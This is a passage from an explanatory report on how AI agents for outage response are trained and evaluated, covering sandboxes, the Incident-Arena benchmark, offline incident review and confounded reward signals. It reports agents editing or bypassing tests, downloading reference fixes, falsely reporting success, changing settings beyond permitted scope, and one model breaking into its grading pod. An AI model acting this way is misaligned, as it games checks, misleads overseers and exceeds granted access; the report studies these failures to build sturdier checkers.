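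Cursor makes training differ from the real product where that helps the model learn, for example by checking more strictly that the model uses its tools correctly. It also watches for bad habits during training and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it ignored every tool except the command line.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, while the open-weight model that Cursor started from scored 36.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7% and the starting model scored 47.3%. Cursor also gave the model extra pretraining on code before practice began, so the gains don't measure the effect of practice alone. For Composer 2.5, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Cursor Fits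 Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Running sandboxes by the million

Amazon's experience shows that practice on this scale is affordable, at least for coding. In *Sandman* (2026), Amazon engineers Yan, Wang and colleagues describe a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. In a later test with small sandboxes, it kept 11,858 running at once. They estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, the specialised chips that run and train the model. Most sandboxes are idle for at least three quarters of their lifetime while the model generates its next action.

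When the agent finishes, the trainer extracts its code changes and applies them in a separate grading sandbox, where the tests run. An earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the trainer now leaves such files out.

A sandbox limits the harm from an agent's failures only if its developers have tested its isolation. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled to block internet access, and all six could reach the internet. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes. The engineers fixed both problems, but they still don't claim protection against malicious jobs, because the sandboxes share the core of the operating system with other jobs on the cluster. One burst of sandbox requests also disrupted other teams' work.

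### Incident-Arena, a sandbox for outages

An agent can practise coding with little more than a copy of a program and its tests, but to practise on outages it needs a whole running system with users. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides 20 outage tasks built on Kubernetes, widely used software for running an application's many programs across servers. Thirteen tasks use a replica of the workplace chat service Slack, six use a business-management application and one uses an online shop. The Slack replica runs 35 groups of programs, which Kubernetes calls pods, and the benchmark adds 12 more to observe the system and generate traffic.

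Each trial starts a fresh cluster on its own cloud server and introduces one or more faults. Some are wrong settings, such as too few database connections. Others are small changes to the code, or problems that emerge while the system runs. The agent has one hour and gets a short description of the trouble, read-only access to measurements and logs, and limited permission to make changes. It can't browse the internet, where it might find the applications' source code.

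When the agent declares the repair finished or runs out of time, the benchmark keeps sending traffic for three more minutes and applies two tests:

- The outcome gate measures whether users are getting service again. It checks the share of requests that succeed, the error rate and the response time against limits taken from a healthy copy.
- The safety gate checks whether the repair lasts and stays in scope. It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then confirms that the fix is still in place, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

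A trial passes only if it clears both gates. No language model is used for grading. Before accepting a task, Fu and colleagues confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The checkout agent's restart could pass the outcome gate, since three minutes may be too short for the leak to fill the memory again. The safety gate would have to catch it, for instance by checking that the leaky release is no longer running.

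The researchers tested ten models from five companies, running three trials at every available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across its settings, at 59%.

| | Passed safety gate | Failed safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed outcome gate | 246 | 625 |

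Agents often found the right repair and still failed. They took a first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference repair. Only 59% of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the service hadn't recovered, either because the agent stopped too early or because it left behind damage from the fault, such as a backlog of messages. In most of the other failures, the agent spoiled its own repair, for instance by fixing the number of database connections and then raising it past a safe limit.

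Longer reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial more than doubled. Training might instil habits that extra reasoning doesn't, such as waiting for a backlog to drain and leaving a working fix alone.

Incident-Arena is a benchmark, so it scores agents but doesn't train them. To train on it, developers would run many attempts at each fault and use the verdicts to update the model's weights. They would need far more than 20 tasks, because a model could memorise 20 repairs. Since the designers can vary the faults, they could generate many versions of each, and keep some applications out of training to test whether the skill transfers. Matching the scale of LEGO-RL's training, with 2,699 tasks, eight attempts at each and three passes, would take about 65,000 attempts. At up to an hour each, these could keep 1,000 servers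 busy for nearly three days.

*SREGym* (2026), which presents another outage benchmark, calls a training version "a clear next step", and smaller projects have begun. *AOI* (2026), for example, describes a system that turns failed diagnoses of cloud faults into corrected training examples. It is less certain that such practice would prepare an agent for a real outage, because production faults overlap and keep arriving. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) simulated these conditions, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

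### Why the checker is the hard part

Developers know which fault they planted, but to get a reliable reward they still have to write a program that recognises a repair. With only an outcome gate, Incident-Arena would have passed 2,129 trials, and 990 of those (46%) failed the safety gate. Weak checks like this are common. According to Fu and colleagues, one earlier benchmark counts an incident as resolved when the alert clears, and another when every service is running.

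A weak check inflates the score in a benchmark, but in training it teaches the model the wrong behaviour. Suppose that in eight attempts at the memory leak, the agent restarts the service four times, rolls back the release twice and does nothing twice. If the checker looks only at the alert, it rewards the restarts and rollbacks equally. Each scores about 0.58, and the model learns to do more of both. The restarts also influence the weights twice as often, because there are twice as many of them. If the checker also tests whether the repair lasts, only the rollbacks earn a reward. They score 1.73, the restarts score −0.58, and the model learns to restart less.

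Agents can also find ways around a good check. Du and colleagues list the problems they found while training coding agents and how often each occurred before they introduced a defence.

| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block internet access with a firewall the agent can't change |
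| The agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| The checker itself applies the correct fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| The checker needs the internet | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| The project isn't fully built | Not measured | Report a set-up failure, not a reward of zero |

The agent's shortcuts do more harm than a checker that applies the fix itself. With such a checker, all eight attempts succeed, so every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. But if two of eight attempts download the fix and the other six fail honestly, the two cheating attempts get all the positive signal. A reward of zero for a set-up failure punishes the agent for something it didn't do, so Du and colleagues exclude these attempts, which made up 2.4–7.1% of the total depending on the harness. They don't claim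 that their defences would stop every way to exploit the reward.

An on-call agent could take similar shortcuts, such as finding the script that injected the fault or tampering with the monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went further in an early version of Incident-Arena, breaking into the separate pod that graded its work and running its own code there. The designers had left out information that the agent needed to submit its answer, and it attacked the grader instead of completing the task.

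Developers can catch many faulty checkers before training by testing whether they accept a correct answer and reject a wrong one, as Fu and colleagues do. Amazon's trainer runs the same check on each coding task, and it rejected two tasks in which an empty answer passed. But this test misses checkers that accept a plausible wrong answer. *Arctic-SWE*, by AI researchers at the data company Snowflake, audited three public sets of coding tasks and found that the checkers for nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong fix. Removing those tasks, or strengthening their checkers, made the trained model better on tasks it hadn't seen.

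Sometimes a practice task gives away its own answer. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a practice environment for diagnosing faults in GPU jobs. On an early version, a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 because the prompts revealed the answers. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296.

A language model can judge repairs that no script anticipates, but models can differ widely in their judgments. Fu and colleagues asked four models to look for cheating in the same 2,272 trials. One flagged 15% as at least suspicious and another flagged 68%. The agent's own report is no more reliable. In a modified task, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 trials, each time after a test that happened to pass between two restorations. The outcome checks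 rejected all 11 reports.

Strict scripted checks avoid these problems but can reject good work. In 448 of Incident-Arena's failed trials, the agent had changed a setting that wasn't on the task's permitted list, and in 70 of those the setting was a neighbouring one in the right part of the system. An experienced engineer might defend some of those changes, but their reasons can't affect the checker's result. An agent trained on the checker would therefore learn the repairs the checker's designers had in mind.

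## The case for reviewing incidents offline

Production outages have no checker to verify an agent's actions, but a person usually resolves them, and the agent's developers can compare what that person did with what the agent did or proposed. Supporters of offline review use this evidence from production, but they don't let the running agent change itself based on it.

Swapnil Haria, a software engineer who builds agents for managing production at Google, explains the case for offline review in the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*. A coding agent can try out an idea in a sandbox, but an agent on a live system might have to drain a cell (take a group of servers out of service) to find out whether its hypothesis was right. Haria doubts that anyone wants a "rookie agent" to do that. Google therefore saves the agent's response at the time of the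 incident and later compares it with the human response.

The comparison also provides the right answer when the agent fails. In the customer-service experiment by Tablan and colleagues, corrections that gave the right answer raised the success rate much more than feedback that indicated only success or failure. A cleared alert indicates, at best, only whether the agent succeeded.

Offline review still lets an agent adapt during an incident. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Diviner, an agent that investigates outages at Meta. It can add, reorder or drop steps in its plan as evidence arrives, but it can't change the stored workflow it started from. Only a review after the incident can turn a successful improvisation into a new version of the workflow. Diviner also takes no action on the systems it investigates, and engineers decide what to do with its findings.

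### The comparison, step by step

Suppose that release 412 of the checkout service leaks memory. The alert fires at three o'clock, and the on-call engineer ends the outage by rolling back to release 411. An offline review would go like this:

1. **Record the incident.** Software saves the alert, the measurements, the logs and every step the agent took, before any of it expires.
2. **Rebuild the human trajectory**, the time-ordered record of what the responders looked at, thought and did. Here the engineer opened the memory graph at 3:04, suspected the new release at 3:09 and rolled it back at 3:12.
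3. **Fix a golden answer**, an expert-verified account of the cause or the right action. Here the cause is a memory leak in release 412, and the right action is a rollback to release 411.
4. **Run the agent on the same evidence.** In such a replay, the agent investigates as if it were three o'clock, but it can't change what happened.
5. **Score the difference** between the agent's answer and the golden one.
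6. **Diagnose the difference** by finding the step at which the agent went wrong.
7. **Change the agent**, for instance by adding an instruction, repairing a tool or retraining the weights.
8. **Rerun all past cases**, because a fix for memory leaks may make the agent worse at database failures.
9. **Release the new version** if it passes, and start recording again.

If an agent was on call during an incident, its developers can directly score the answer it gave. To test any later version, they need to replay the incident.

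### Finding out what people did

Rebuilding the human trajectory is hard. Haria estimates that Google might have 1,000 incidents a day, and that in 99% of them nobody has a usable record of what the on-call engineer did to fix the problem. Large incidents have postmortems, written reports with a timeline of the response, but someone has to convert them into a form that a program can compare with an agent's output. The team first asked colleagues to fill in spreadsheets, which they were reluctant to do.

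Without a common vocabulary, an agent could choose the same action as the engineer and still fail the comparison. In the team's first list of standard actions, "escalate" meant handing a problem to another service's on-call engineer. Elsewhere at Google it meant raising an incident's severity, so the team switched to "delegate".

Google now automates much of this work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe IRM-Analyzer, a system that puts the chat messages, incident notes and typed commands from an incident in order and extracts the actions people took, the tools they used and the hypotheses they considered. Microsoft does something similar for its database services. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model turns each resolved incident into a graph of problems, actions and observations, linked by cause and time.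 Patterns that recur across incidents become reusable pieces of workflow.

Google also collects golden answers while the on-call engineer still remembers the incident. When the engineer declares it mitigated, meaning that it no longer harms users, the software suggests which specific mitigations ended it. The engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. This takes much less effort than filling in a spreadsheet, though a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right.

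### Bronze, silver and gold data

Experts can't verify every incident, so Google sorts its evaluation data into three quality levels: bronze, silver and gold. Bronze labels come from programs that apply rules of thumb. Silver labels also come from programs, but Google measures their reliability against expert-verified cases and requires a minimum quality. Human experts verify the gold labels.

Wrong labels distort the agent's score. Suppose an agent chooses the right action 90% of the time, and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the agent's mistakes. The agent's choices will then match the labels only about 81% of the time, and the agent will look worse than it is. If the labels contain the same mistakes the agent makes, such as blaming the latest release, the two could match 100% of the time while both were wrong in one case out of ten.

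Google corrects for this by regularly having experts check a varied sample of incidents, which produces new gold data and shows how far to trust the silver labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the goal is to measure an agent's true precision, whereas bronze data would give only its observed precision. They want to know the margin of error before they let an agent act in production.

### Google's nightly evaluations

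Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether a new version is fit for release. It grades the agents' actions and reasoning separately.

A conventional program marks the agent's mitigation correct only if it matches every detail of the golden answer, such as the specific program and version to roll back, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" does not count. Google uses these results to compute precision, the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and recall, the share of incidents for which it proposes the correct mitigation. If an agent faces 200 incidents, proposes a mitigation in 120 of them and gets 90 right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 45%. An agent that hands over to a person when it is unsure lowers its recall but not its precision, so precision matters more for an agent that acts alone.

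A language model grades the agent's reasoning because a program can't check it by exact text matching. The model compares the agent's investigation and tool calls with those in golden trajectories. A lenient grader is therefore unlikely to pass a bad action because the explanation was persuasive.

When AI Operator, Google's first responder to production alerts, gets an incident wrong, the judging model also critiques its logic and files a bug with a plan for improving the agent. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, tell Google's customers that whatever proposes a fix must never grade it, because an optimizer that grades itself learns to raise its score without improving the agent. They also advise developers to trust the change in a model-graded score between two versions more than the score itself.

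### What AI Operator may do alone

AI Operator investigates alerts by itself and, in minor incidents, may also apply the mitigation without approval. For critical operations, an engineer has to review and accept its proposal. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its permitted limits, it passes the incident to a person along with its investigation history. A separate safety system controls how it carries out changes and can require approval for an action that would normally need none.

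Google widens these permissions gradually. An agent starts by proposing mitigations that people must approve, and it can act alone in a specific, well-bounded type of incident only after a sustained record of success against the gold data. Developers also use the gold data to decide what to fix in the agent. When Haria and Llamas gave their interview, before the 2026 paper, Google's production agents still needed human approval for every change.

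Once AI Operator handles a type of incident alone, engineers stop producing new trajectories for it. Later offline tests must rely on older cases, or on experts who work out afterwards what the right action would have been. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't give its success rate, so outsiders can't judge how well the evaluation works.

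### Preserving the evidence at Datadog

Datadog sells monitoring software, and its agent, Bits Investigation, looks for the causes of customers' outages. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a reasonable change that made the agent worse. The developers had it start each investigation with the name of the affected service. This worked in a handful of tests, but in other cases it pulled in irrelevant signals that confused the agent. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so the team noticed only when investigations inside the company started going wrong on a wide scale.

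Testing each tool separately didn't help, because the agent often retrieved the right signals and then combined them incorrectly. The team also tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems had changed, some signals had expired, and nobody had a way to combine the results. Google has the same problem with expiry, and Haria says logs might disappear after 20 or 30 days.

Datadog labels each incident with its root cause, which the agent never sees, and a world snapshot, which records the signals that were available at the time and how they were related. For a program that crashed because it ran out of memory, the snapshot would preserve the queries for finding its memory measurements, logs and release history. Datadog builds a simulated environment from the snapshot and includes unrelated services and errors, because the agent did unrealistically well without them. Each environment is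 isolated so that evidence from one incident can't leak into another.

At Meta, Ghosh and colleagues also save the tools' original responses and withhold the postmortem from the agent, because it contains conclusions that people reached later. They record whether each query returned data, found nothing or failed. Otherwise the agent could mistake a query that timed out for proof that a symptom was absent.

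### Turning user feedback into labels

Datadog's engineers wrote the early labels by hand from the company's own alerts, but this took too long. The company now starts from customers' comments on the agent's investigations. A customer may write only that "it was slow". Bits Investigation looks up the related signals, identifies the slow service, and drafts a causal chain from the alert to the root cause. A reviewer then checks the draft. This cut validation time per label by more than 95% in a single week, and collecting labels through the product made their number grow about ten times as fast.

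The draft also has to identify the underlying cause. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an alert about a program that kept crashing. An early version of the agent correctly reported that the program had run out of memory. A later version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory. If the golden answer had mentioned only the memory shortage, both versions would have passed.

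This method has a weakness, since the agent helps write the answers that Datadog later uses to grade it. If the agent tends to overlook certain kinds of causes, its drafts may omit them too. The customer's feedback limits this risk because it comes from outside the agent. Datadog also compared the drafts with human judgments and gives each draft a confidence score. But as Datadog has come to trust the process, it has reduced human review and now flags only labels that score below a threshold.

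### Scoring one incident

Suppose the checkout agent replays the three o'clock outage. Like the engineer, it identifies the leak in release 412 as the cause, but it proposes a different action.

| | Engineer | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Memory leak in release 412 | Memory leak in release 412 | Match |
| Evidence | Memory rising steadily since the release | The same graph, plus a log of failed orders | Supported |
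| Action | Roll back to release 411 | Restart checkout and double its memory | No match |

Google's exact scoring gives a wrong action no credit, however good the diagnosis. The reviewer's main job is to find out why an agent that knew the cause chose the wrong remedy. Haria's team sorts such failures by whether the agent missed a step, called a tool incorrectly, misread a tool's output or lacked the tool it needed.

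Here the saved record shows that the agent did consider a rollback. It asked the release system for earlier versions, the query timed out, and the agent concluded that none existed. The reviewer might record:

- The agent found the right cause and supported it with evidence.
- The action was wrong. More memory would have postponed the next crash by a few hours.
- The agent went wrong when it took a failed query for an empty list.
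- The tool should report a timeout as an error, and the agent should then try again or ask a person.
- Nobody tried the agent's action, so its effect is an estimate.

Live learning would have rewarded the restart for clearing the alert. The offline review instead leads to fixing one tool, which could help in any incident where the agent looks up releases. The last entry also matters, because the agent's action can differ from the engineer's without being worse, and it is debatable whether the engineer's choice should be the standard.

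A reviewer can also give partial credit. Ghosh and colleagues separately score whether Diviner found the exact cause, whether it pointed the engineers in a useful direction, and how well the evidence supported its claims. It found the exact cause in 45% of scored incidents and a useful direction in 60%, and its evidence score averaged 80%. On memory leaks and exhausted resources, it found the exact cause only 30% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this largely to missing evidence, such as timelines of memory use, which a better model alone wouldn't supply.

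### From a diagnosis to a release

Meta proposes the smallest change that could fix each recurring failure. If the agent lacked a diagnostic check, the proposal adds it to a skill, a reusable set of instructions for one check. If the agent ran its checks in the wrong order, the proposal changes the workflow, and if it couldn't get the evidence, the proposal changes a tool. If the grading model made the mistake, the reviewers correct its scoring rules without changing the agent.

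Software then tests a proposed change by replaying the same incidents with the old and new versions, giving both the same alert and the same saved tool responses. The new version must do better on the cases that prompted the change, without becoming noticeably slower or less accurate on others. The person who owns the skill or workflow then inspects the change and the test results, and can approve, revise or reject the change. Meta can still withdraw a change after it is approved.

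The process has run more than 100 times and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, and the quality of the updated skills rose by 20–40%. Ghosh and colleagues warn that these are early before-and-after comparisons on few incidents. They don't claim to have shown that the updates improve future investigations, which would require testing both versions on later incidents not used in the update.

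Replay has produced firmer evidence about the system as a whole. On the same past incidents, Anthropic's Claude scored 11 points higher at finding the exact cause with Diviner's workflows, tools and other software than without them (95% confidence interval: 3 to 20 points). In live use, engineers in groups with expert-written skills and workflows ended incidents about 52% faster with Diviner's help, while the difference was 0–10% in groups without them. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as staffing or the kinds of incidents they faced, but the pattern suggests that expert knowledge people have checked in advance can help a great deal.

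Datadog reruns its full set of tens of thousands of cases every week. Recently, a new way for the agent to reason about its tools did very well on a small subset, but the full set exposed a regression. The company also runs the full set when a new AI model comes out. With Claude Opus 4.5, Datadog learned within days which kinds of investigation had improved and which had got worse.

Some developers add a limited live trial. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which a new version that passes the offline tests handles part of the live traffic while the old version handles the rest. The developers compare customer satisfaction with the two versions over the same period. Such a trial would be riskier for an on-call agent, and with few outages a day it would also take a long time to show a difference.

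### Shadow mode

Developers can also collect evidence by running an agent in shadow mode, in which it proposes an action while a person acts. Scale AI's *State of AI Readiness Report 2022* describes the general idea as running two models at the same time, with one serving the customer. An on-call agent in shadow mode receives the same alert as the engineer and investigates with read-only tools. Its developers record the action it proposes and compare it with what the engineer did.

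Shadow mode solves the problem of expiring data because the agent sees the real signals while they still exist. It also covers the outages that occur, including kinds nobody thought to put in a test set. Google's engineers say the comparison is easy when the agent recommended the action the responders took, so the cases that need study are the mismatches.

Timing can spoil the comparison, though. Diviner typically needs about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion. If the engineer rolls back release 412 after ten minutes, the agent will see memory use fall and can infer that the release was the cause. A fair test would have to ignore anything the agent learned after the engineer acted. The engineer also shouldn't see the agent's proposal first, or agreement may only mean that the engineer followed it. Many companies show the proposal anyway because it can speed up the repair, which makes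 it less useful as a test.

Shadow mode also can't show what the agent's action would have done. This is less of a problem for new software, because developers can send it a copy of real user requests and compare its replies with the old version's. Pavlenko and colleagues call this "flighting" and say that setting it up is still mostly manual work. But nobody can test a restart on the live checkout service without actually restarting it. According to GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, testing an agent only on its recommendations reveals little about whether it can safely carry out changes. Agents in Incident-Arena often chose the right repair and then spoiled it, a failure that shadow mode would miss.

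### A general-purpose version from Microsoft

Most companies can't build a system like Google's. In November 2026, Microsoft described a similar process for agents built on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. A fall in quality scores, a new model or a scheduled review starts the process. The developers first rule out causes outside the agent, such as a broken tool, a change in what users ask for or a revised grading rule. The software then selects a varied sample of recent conversations, and people review the labels.

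Next, a program called Agent Optimizer searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions or a better model. The developers' release software turns the best candidate into a proposed change for an engineer to review. Before release, the candidate must also pass tests on cases that were not used in the search.

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes a version of offline review that starts from recurring failures. It turns past conversations into scenarios with a simulated user and runs the unchanged agent on them first. If the old failure doesn't recur, the process doesn't count it as fixed by the optimizer. When there is enough evidence, the process tests changes on different examples from those used to propose them; otherwise, it uses the same examples for both and reports the limitation. Developers may find that no proposed change is worth adopting.

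This process is riskier for on-call work than Datadog's replay, because the optimizer runs the agent's real tools while testing. Microsoft warns that a run can change connected systems even if nobody releases a candidate. An agent replaying the checkout outage could restart the real checkout service unless its developers had given it read-only access or isolated test systems. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* doesn't recommend the preview optimizer for production workloads. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported in November that the optimizer was still in preview, although the part that finds recurring failures had become generally available.

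### A loop with checks between its steps

Offline review is still a feedback loop, because production outcomes lead to changes in the agent, and those changes affect later outcomes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Google's process a "continuous, self-improving feedback loop". It is slower than Cursor's five-hour cycle because each change must go through people and tests first.

If someone wrongly records the restart as the fix for the checkout outage, an agent that writes its own memory could act on the mistake at the next alert. In offline review, an expert may catch it when checking the golden answer. If the expert misses it, replaying other memory-leak incidents may show that the new version does worse, and the owner of the workflow can still reject the change. Offline review takes time and skilled labour, and the agent keeps its old faults in the meantime.

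Companies are now automating some of these checks, which brings offline review closer to live learning. Datadog's reviewers no longer have to see every label. *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* (Malesevic and Heiser, 2026) describes AI Insights, a Google system that continuously reviews known incidents, extracts lessons and makes them available to agents during later investigations. The paper doesn't mention anyone approving the lessons first. If nobody does, Google's agents already learn live through memory, alongside the slower process that governs their releases. Meta keeps more control over the memory of its agent, Diviner, which consults a fixed snapshot of incidents that people have reviewed. Diviner may use a past case only to suggest a hypothesis, which it must then confirm with current evidence.

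## Whether production outcomes can be trusted as a training signal

An agent that learns live trains on production outcomes without anyone reviewing the cases, so the outcomes themselves must show accurately whether it acted well. But an alert may clear for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, and training may teach the agent to produce a good signal without doing the work. More data reduces noise but corrects neither error, so training on more alerts would only reinforce the wrong lesson.

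### A restart that does nothing

Suppose the on-call agent gets 200 alerts. Half are mild, and 80% of those clear without help. The other half are severe, and only 20% of those do. Suppose also that restarting the service has no effect. The agent restarts it for 90 of the mild alerts, where a restart seems safe, and for 10 of the severe ones. It leaves the other 100 alone.

| | Mild alerts | Severe alerts | All alerts |
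|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 72 of 90 clear (80%) | 2 of 10 clear (20%) | 74 of 100 clear (74%) |
| Left alone | 8 of 10 clear (80%) | 18 of 90 clear (20%) | 26 of 100 clear (26%) |

A useless action looks 48 points better than doing nothing because the agent mostly used it on alerts that were about to clear anyway. Severity is a confounder here because it influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

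Confounding can even make a harmful action look good. If a restart lowered an alert's chance of clearing by ten percentage points, 63 of the 90 mild alerts and 1 of the 10 severe ones would clear after a restart. The overall clearance rate would be 64%, still 38 points higher than for the alerts the agent left alone, even though restarting made both mild and severe alerts less likely to clear. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

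Production alerts often clear without anyone's help. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes how Huawei's cloud keeps checking a service after an alert and clears some alerts automatically. *AlertGuardian* (2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at one company and found that some systems raised tens of thousands a day without any failure. An agent that acted on such alerts would often get credit for fixing problems that cleared on their own or never existed.

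How much this harms the agent depends on how it learns. An agent that writes notes might record that restarting cleared 74 of 100 checkout alerts, which repeats the error in full. Policy-gradient training is less exposed to the error if the agent learns from its own recent actions, because it compares actions taken in the same situation. Suppose a cleared alert scores 0.75 and a persistent one −0.25, whatever the agent did. In mild cases, restarting and waiting would then both average 0.55, so training would not favor the restart.

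That protection depends on scoring inaction the same way. If the only alternative to a restart is waking a human, which always scores 0, a useless restart scores 0.55 points higher in every mild case. The agent would learn to restart services instead of calling people, and nothing in its reward would show that the restarts had no effect.

### Comparing like with like

If the record shows how severe each alert was, the error is easy to remove by comparing alerts of similar severity. Mild alerts clear 80% of the time and severe ones 20% of the time, with or without a restart, so the restart makes no difference in either group.

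To get one overall figure, statisticians average the groups according to how common they are among all alerts. Write $x$ for the severity, and $do(\text{restart})$ for restarting every service whatever its condition. Then

$$P(\text{clear} \mid do(\text{restart})) = \sum_x P(\text{clear} \mid \text{restart}, x)\,P(x).$$

Mild and severe alerts each make up half of the total, so this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. The same calculation for the alerts left alone also gives 50%. The 74% was misleading because it weighted the groups by how often the agent restarted them, as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1.

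Microsoft faced this problem with broken servers in its cloud. When its control software loses contact with a server, it can reboot the server or move the customers' virtual machines to a healthy one, which takes spare capacity. The old rules chose between these actions based on diagnostic signals, such as error codes and how often the server had failed before. The rebooted servers differed from the others as a result, so Microsoft couldn't tell from the raw logs which action worked better.

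*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this without running new experiments on the repairs. Real servers differ in too many ways to sort into two groups, so the system uses one model to predict a server's downtime from the signals and another to predict which action the old rules would choose. It then measures whether downtime was longer or shorter than predicted when the old rules made an unexpected choice. This comparison is fairer because it removes the part of the outcome that the server's recorded condition explains.

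In production, average downtime was 53% lower than under the old rules, which were simple and hand-written, and so easy to beat. In a simulator, downtime was over 14% lower than with the best rival method.

The adjustment works only if the record contains everything that influenced the choice. Microsoft's old rules met that condition because a program chose each action from signals that it also logged. Human engineers often act on information that isn't logged. For example, an engineer may decide not to restart checkout after hearing in the corridor that a colleague is already repairing the database. If the alert then clears, the log shows a recovery without a restart, and later analysis can't account for the conversation.

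### Letting chance choose the action

Deciding at random whether to restart removes the error even when nobody recorded severity, because nothing about the alert can influence the decision. If the agent tosses a coin at each of the 200 alerts, it will restart about 50 mild and 50 severe cases and leave about as many of each alone. About 50 of the restarted alerts and 50 of those left alone will clear, correctly showing that the restart has no effect.

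Microsoft has done this with real repairs. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicted which servers were about to fail and chose among several responses according to set probabilities. In one example from the paper, Narya had a 10% chance of doing nothing, a 60% chance of placing no new customers on the server, and a 30% chance of moving the existing ones elsewhere. Jeffrey He explains in *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* that the group with no action served as the control. A later version assigned more servers to the responses that were doing best, while still trying the others.

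Across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions to customers' virtual machines by 26% on average compared with the earlier fixed procedure. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35%. The fixed procedure handled every server it expected to fail in the same way, so Microsoft never learned what another response would have done. It could also become harmful without anyone noticing. For example, a drop in processor speed might at first signal a coming failure, so moving customers off the server would make sense. If an update later slowed processors on purpose to save energy, the procedure would keep moving customers off healthy servers.

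Microsoft has since built a successor that cut reboots by a further 36% or more, according to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. But randomising repairs isn't always acceptable. Zhang and colleagues rejected it for servers that had already stopped responding, because choosing repairs without considering each server's condition would give many of them the wrong one. They randomised only whether the old rules or the new system handled a server.

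Even that took care, because one repair can affect the next. If a reboot leaves a hardware fault in place, the server soon fails again. If the experiment had picked a policy at random for each repair, a fault that the old rules had failed to fix might have counted against the new system. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept each server under the same policy throughout the experiment. Lyft's switchback tests change the algorithm for a whole region at once to deal with a similar kind of interference.

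### Effects that arrive late

Some results appear long after the warning. Levy and colleagues describe a server that a prediction system gave a 70% chance of failing. Nobody intervened, and for 31 hours that looked like the right decision. Then the server crashed and took 17 virtual machines offline. It probably had a faulty disk.

Gazi and colleagues distinguish problems in which an action affects only its own reward from those in which it also changes later situations. Developers who score each alert separately treat on-call work as the first kind, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a memory leak fills the checkout service's memory every six hours. The alert returns after each restart but not after a rollback, yet both actions get the same score.

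Adding up the rewards over time makes the problem worse. In a week, the rollback earns 0.75 points once, while the restarts clear 28 alerts and earn 21 points. The agent scores highest by leaving the fault in place and earning a reward for each repair. Developers can avoid this by penalizing outages instead of rewarding repairs. If the agent loses a point for each alert, it loses 28 points a week by restarting and one by rolling back.

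Published reward rules can also have the weakness of rewarding each repair. For example, *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives an agent +1 for resolving an incident, 0 for a partial fix or for passing the incident to a human, and a penalty for a failed or harmful action.

Waiting longer before scoring makes it harder to tell what caused the outcome. The leak is invisible after ten minutes and visible after a day, but by then other teams have shipped releases, traffic has risen and fallen, and a colleague may have changed the configuration. Any of these could also explain why checkout is healthy or broken. Randomising evens out such influences, but a longer window includes more of them, so the developers need more incidents.

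Recovery time is a poor substitute for a longer window. Ghosh and colleagues analysed several thousand reviewed incidents at Meta and found that the median time to end one varied more than tenfold, both between kinds of cause and within them. Engineers ended some incidents by reverting a change, but others required repairing data or retraining a model. An agent that happened to get the easy incidents would look fast regardless of its skill.

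### Overlapping causes and hidden faults

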